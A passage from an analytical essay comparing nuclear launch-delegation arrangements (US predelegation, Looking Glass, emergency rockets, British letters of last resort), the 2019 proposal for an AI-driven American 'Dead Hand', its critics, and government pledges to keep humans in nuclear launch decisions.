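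The American authority lapsed as soon as a commander could communicate with the president or a successor, but Feaver and Geers think it would have been hard to hand control back during a fast-moving crisis. The parallel *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told that commander to warn his manned forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets, which was not possible with ballistic missiles.

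Eisenhower accepted delegation reluctantly. He worked on the drafts himself so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and thought that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He also had reason to worry about senior commanders. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off, a pre-emptive strike that none of the published conditions allowed.

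#### The instructions of 1968

By 1964 the instructions had a code name, "Furtherance". If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which was responsible and even if the attack was conventional or accidental (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*).

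On 14 October 1968 Defense Secretary Clark Clifford recommended changing these orders. According to the meeting record released through the National Security Archive, he told President Lyndon Johnson that they existed "to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command". Under the new version, commanders could respond against one country alone, give a limited response to a small or accidental attack, and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the change essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the new version the next day.

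Burr calls the old response "nearly automatic", although officers would have ordered it. They had to establish that an attack had happened and that the president was gone, but their orders then allowed only one response. In that respect they were like the operator in Podvig's comparison, who turns a key whenever a red light comes on. The 1968 change gave them back some judgement. The change is better evidence that leaders wanted officers to think before retaliating than anything known about the crew of the Soviet reserve post, because the surviving record of the meeting includes a reason for it.

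It is unclear how long American commanders kept this authority. Feaver and Geers report that in 1976 the United States planned to revoke some or all of it. Blair wrote in 1993 that variants had existed until at least the mid-1980s and presumably remained in effect. Both accounts could be right if the revocation was partial. In 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements survived, while the White House declined to comment. Blair called the American arrangement the country's own doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". The comparison is fair for the conditions for launch, but in the American version people would have checked whether those conditions were met.

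### A general in the air and orders on a rocket

The United States also tried to keep its communications working. *The Airborne Command Post System* (Boensch, 2024) recounts that Strategic Air Command kept an aircraft in the air continuously from 3 February 1961 to 24 July 1990, with a general and a battle staff on board. Its call sign was Looking Glass because it mirrored the functions of the underground headquarters. If an enemy destroyed the headquarters, the aircraft could still relay the president's order to the bombers and missiles.

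In April 1967, in a test from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, an airborne crew launched a Minuteman missile by radio for the first time. The military had developed the method because Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten the underground launch centres. Airborne crews had no access to nuclear-armed missiles in peacetime, except for testing. They could take over a launch only if the crews on the ground were dead or gave them access. As with Perimeter, a radio signal could launch a missile whose crew had been killed, but the signal came from officers in an aircraft who could still receive reports and orders.

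Boensch describes the aircraft as a way to deliver presidential authority and does not say whether the general could act without it. He may have been able to, because the 1968 instructions, according to Burr, arranged for a commander's "personal authority" to pass to someone else if the commander was unavailable, and a general already in the air would have been an obvious choice.

America's counterpart to the Soviet command missile was the Emergency Rocket Communications System. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System* dates the start of planning to 1961. The final version went on duty in late 1967, about seventeen years before Perimeter, on six Minuteman II missiles in Missouri. By the mid-1980s there were up to twelve. Each carried two radio transmitters in place of a warhead, to broadcast a recorded attack order to bombers and ground-based forces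 within its line of sight. The museum says the missiles could transmit for up to 30 minutes, but Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2025) reports that the signal was readable for 14 to 22 minutes in test flights over the Pacific. The Air Force retired the system in 1991, after secure satellites had made it unnecessary.

To record the order, the crew commander read out a long series of code letters while his deputy checked each one, and they recorded it again if he made a mistake. This guarded against a garbled order, but it did not test whether the country was really under attack. Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System* describes the broadcast as automatic, but somebody still had to decide to use the rocket, as The War Zone's *This ICBM-Launched Satellite Could Transmit Nuclear Codes* points out. The same article quotes a suggestion that American missiles would have launched themselves on receiving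 the signal if their crews were dead. The Soviet command missile was designed to trigger launches in this way, but the article's wording presents the American version as a guess, and the other accounts of the rocket do not mention it.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Each British prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. According to Forces News, each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe. It contains instructions for the commander to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain and everyone in authority is dead. As far as the outlet knows, the prime minister can choose from four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under American or Australian command if possible.

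No official document confirms this list. Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* that the Ministry of Defence, answering an information request in 2026, said it held no record of the options. The list could still be right, because a prime minister could learn the options in a private briefing. *The bomber will always get through* (2024) argues that the letters matter far less than most people assume, and they would indeed apply only if nobody was left to give an order.

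The commander has to decide whether that has happened. He can listen to any broadcast, but if he transmits a question he may reveal his position to an enemy submarine. In one of the last tests, which takes several days, he checks whether *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, has gone silent (Arms Control Wonk, 2007). A broken transmitter could silence *Today*, but not foreign stations, which would be reporting Britain's destruction if it had occurred.

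A submarine commander can wait because an enemy would struggle to find his submarine, so his missiles would probably survive another week. The officers in a Soviet reserve post might have had only minutes before further warheads destroyed the missiles they were supposed to launch.

The letters also separate two questions that Perimeter's officers might have faced together. The prime minister decides before any attack whether Britain should retaliate, and the commander decides whether an attack has happened. The commander has to answer both only if the prime minister has told him to use his judgement. A prime minister can also secretly forbid retaliation, so an enemy would still have to fear it. A Soviet leader who did not want the reserve post to retaliate could only withhold the preliminary command.

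| Arrangement | When the leader grants authority | Who acts without the leader | On what evidence | How the authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, automated mode | During an alarm or a crisis | Duty officers in a reserve post | Sensor reports of explosions, and lost contact | Apparently when contact returns |
| US predelegation | In peacetime, as a standing instruction | A few senior commanders | A confirmed attack, and no contact with higher authority | When the president or a successor is in reach |
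| US airborne posts and radio rockets | With the launch order itself | Possibly a general with delegated authority | No published rule for acting alone | No published rule |
| British letters | On taking office | A submarine commander | Days of listening to broadcasts | When a surviving authority can give orders |

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists suggested in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) that a machine should take over part of the launch decision, because new weapons were leaving the president too little time to make it. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and a submarine-launched one about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might take six, according to a RAND engineer they quoted. Stealthy cruise missiles might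 arrive without any warning.

They considered three conventional answers. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, prepare to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or place its own fast weapons near its rivals' borders to push them towards arms control. They said all three had drawbacks. Absorbing a strike would mean accepting many deaths and possibly losing the leadership, and would require radically changing a modernisation plan that already cost $494 billion over a decade.

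Their fourth option was a system that used artificial intelligence (AI). The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, pick the response that fitted it and direct the forces to carry it out. They wrote that this would go far beyond Perimeter, because the system would assess the incoming threat itself.

It would also act much earlier than Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions. This system would respond to weapons still in flight, so a convincing false alarm could start a war. It would automate launch on warning, which Soviet planners had rejected for their own leaders when they chose to ride out an attack. The first of the three conventional answers is close to that Soviet choice, and it removes much of the time pressure that the argument for the machine depends on.

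The article caused an outcry. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised it as a plan to give AI control over the launch button. The authors had been more hesitant, writing that the country "may need" such a system, that AI had numerous failures, and that their main concern was to get the problem of shrinking decision time recognised. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, admitted that they had chosen a provocative title to attract readers and had not expected so much interest, most of it critical.

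O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the claim about response time. He wrote that a gliding warhead is harder to track than an ordinary one but slower over a long distance, so the president would have more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could hit a port but could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. He accepted that cruise missiles fired from submarines could threaten Washington, but said they had done so for decades. That means the danger is not new, but it does not show that a president could respond to such an attack in time, which was also a problem during the Cold War.

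O'Brien's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that an enemy has strong reason to feed false data to American sensors before a crisis, and would attack the sensors and their networks in a war. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go. O'Brien replied that a Go program always has the true positions of the pieces, while a launch system's sensor data might be false. He recommended mobile command posts, the ability to refuel the president's aircraft in flight, or letters like Britain's. These protect the leader or delegate the decision, and a submarine carrying a letter does not need to fire within minutes.

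#### A switch between manual and automatic

Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. After the election, the president would now go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would analyse warning data and remind him of his choice. In automatic mode, the system would match the attack to one of his choices and would itself authorize the response.

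This approach addresses a real weakness. The paper says that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and might have less than ten minutes to make their first nuclear decision. Peacetime practice would help, but manual mode or an ordinary exercise could provide it. Automatic mode also allows a launch with no further human decision, even though the paper says the approach avoids giving AI decision-making authority. That claim holds only if the president's earlier choice counts as the decision, and leaders who switched on a fully automatic Perimeter could have made the same claim.

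As a safeguard, several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed. Suppose there are three, and each mistakes harmless data for an attack once in 100 times. If their errors are independent, all three will make that mistake together once in a million times. If the same unusual sunlight or the same deception misleads all three, their agreement is weak evidence. The rule also has a drawback in a real attack. If each algorithm independently misses 5 percent of attacks, they will disagree in about 14 percent of them, and a person will have to decide in the minutes that the system was supposed to save.

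In a crisis, the president would switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary that he had done so. Belyakov had proposed nearly the same thing to the Soviet Central Committee in 1985. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the rationale for such an announcement is that an enemy has less reason to test a government's resolve if the response no longer depends on it. But as with Belyakov's notice, the enemy might not believe the announcement, or might take it as preparation for an attack.

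### What governments promise about AI and launch

Governments have since publicly promised to keep people in the decision. The wording often doesn't specify whether a person must switch the system on, assess if an attack is real, or fire.

The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* explains that the phrase has historically meant a person who both checks the information from the command system and makes the launch decision. The Association objects that the promise lacks detail and does not address several dangerous uses of AI. In a joint paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that year, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends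 the promise to the people who interpret the warning data.

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China reached a narrower agreement in November 2024. Shanahan (2025) summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* as a rule that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch. The White House account of the meeting mentioned only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording does not cover the assessment of an alarm or specify when a person has to decide.

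On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to the United Nations record, the resolution calls for "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and the vote on the draft was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

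Three of the governments that voted against the resolution had already promised human control, so a vote against it was not necessarily a vote for automatic launch. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote with the Trump administration's hostility to international rules for AI. The US government had complained that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to a "global governance regime". Russia's vote is even weaker evidence of its practice. If Khalin is right that the upgraded post in the Urals can work in automatic mode, Russia would have had a particular reason to oppose a resolution that covers whole command systems, but there is no evidence that this was its motive.

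India restated its position at the UN on 19 October 2026 (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). Its delegate, Manish Tewari, said that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons (The Tribune, *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*).

| Statement | What a person must do | Would it rule out an automatic mode that leaders switch on? |
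|---|---|---|
| US review, 2022 | Check the information and make the launch decision | Yes, on the phrase's historical meaning |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Take part in informing and executing the decision | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Unclear |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Control and oversee the command system | Probably, but it names no particular step |
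| India, 2026 | Take the decision to use nuclear weapons | Unclear |

The answers in the last column are unclear where a government could claim that its leader made the launch decision when switching the system on. A promise that no system will launch unless a person acts after the attack begins would remove this ambiguity. It would also cover simple machines such as Surikov's trigger, which needed only sensors and a circuit and so might not have been covered by a promise limited to AI.

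Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, is more worried about the earlier steps. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports him saying on 20 October that the margin for human judgement was narrowing, "including in the nuclear domain". He said that AI is spreading into early warning and intelligence gathering, and that it is hard to tell at what point people lose control. All five major nuclear powers, including the four that voted against the resolution, have helped to fund his institute's new centre on the subject.

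### Delegation, automatic launch and secrecy

In the known cases, leaders accepted delegation to officers more readily than automatic launch. Eisenhower and his successors gave commanders standing authority, British prime ministers rely on submarine commanders, and the Soviet Union probably left the last step to duty officers. No reliable account shows any government leaving an automatic system switched on in peacetime. Feaver told the Senate that machines had been able to replace people in the launch sequence for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had understood that doing so would be "foolhardy in the extreme". He was speaking mainly of the United States, and Belyakov, a senior Soviet official, did want an automatic system.

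Two possible exceptions may still leave the decision to attack with people. Lowther and McGiffin write that early B-52 bombers had a "dead man's switch", which would set off the bombs if enemy defences had incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a certain altitude. If so, a machine would have detonated the bombs, but only after people had sent the bomber to attack. The nearest thing to an official announcement of automatic retaliation is North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022, which orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. Under the law, the strike would follow a plan decided in advance, so it may describe standing orders to officers, like the American instructions before 1968.

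Governments may have preferred officers as much for convenience as on principle. Feaver and Geers describe predelegation as essentially free compared with a communications network that could survive anything. Eisenhower could adopt it in 1957 with written instructions, when no computer could have done the job. The United States also needed a machine less once it had submarines at sea and a general in the air at all times.

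Secrecy makes the pattern harder to trust. During the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson denied that commanders had any advance authority, although he had approved their instructions that March. His adviser McGeorge Bundy urged him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. Burr found that the subject could not be discussed freely even in top secret studies of the command system. The first published reference he knew of appeared in 1983, more than twenty years after Eisenhower approved the instructions. A comparison of governments made from public sources in 1980 would have missed the most important case of delegation.

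An automatic system might stay hidden even longer. The officers who hold delegated authority and whoever would replace them have to know about it, while a small group of engineers and commanders could keep an automatic launch circuit secret. The American documents also came out through a declassification process that Russia, China and North Korea do not have. If three governments had secretly installed automatic launch, and each secret had an independent 50 percent chance of coming out by now, there would still be a one in eight chance that nobody outside had heard of any of them. But a government that relied on automatic launch to deter an attack would have a strong reason to announce it.

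A fair test would need cases in which leaders had a workable design for each arrangement and chose between them. American leaders may have made such a choice, but Feaver did not name an occasion in his testimony. The closest case is the Soviet rejection of Surikov's trigger, though the evidence is one engineer's recollection, supported by Danilevich's more general denial.
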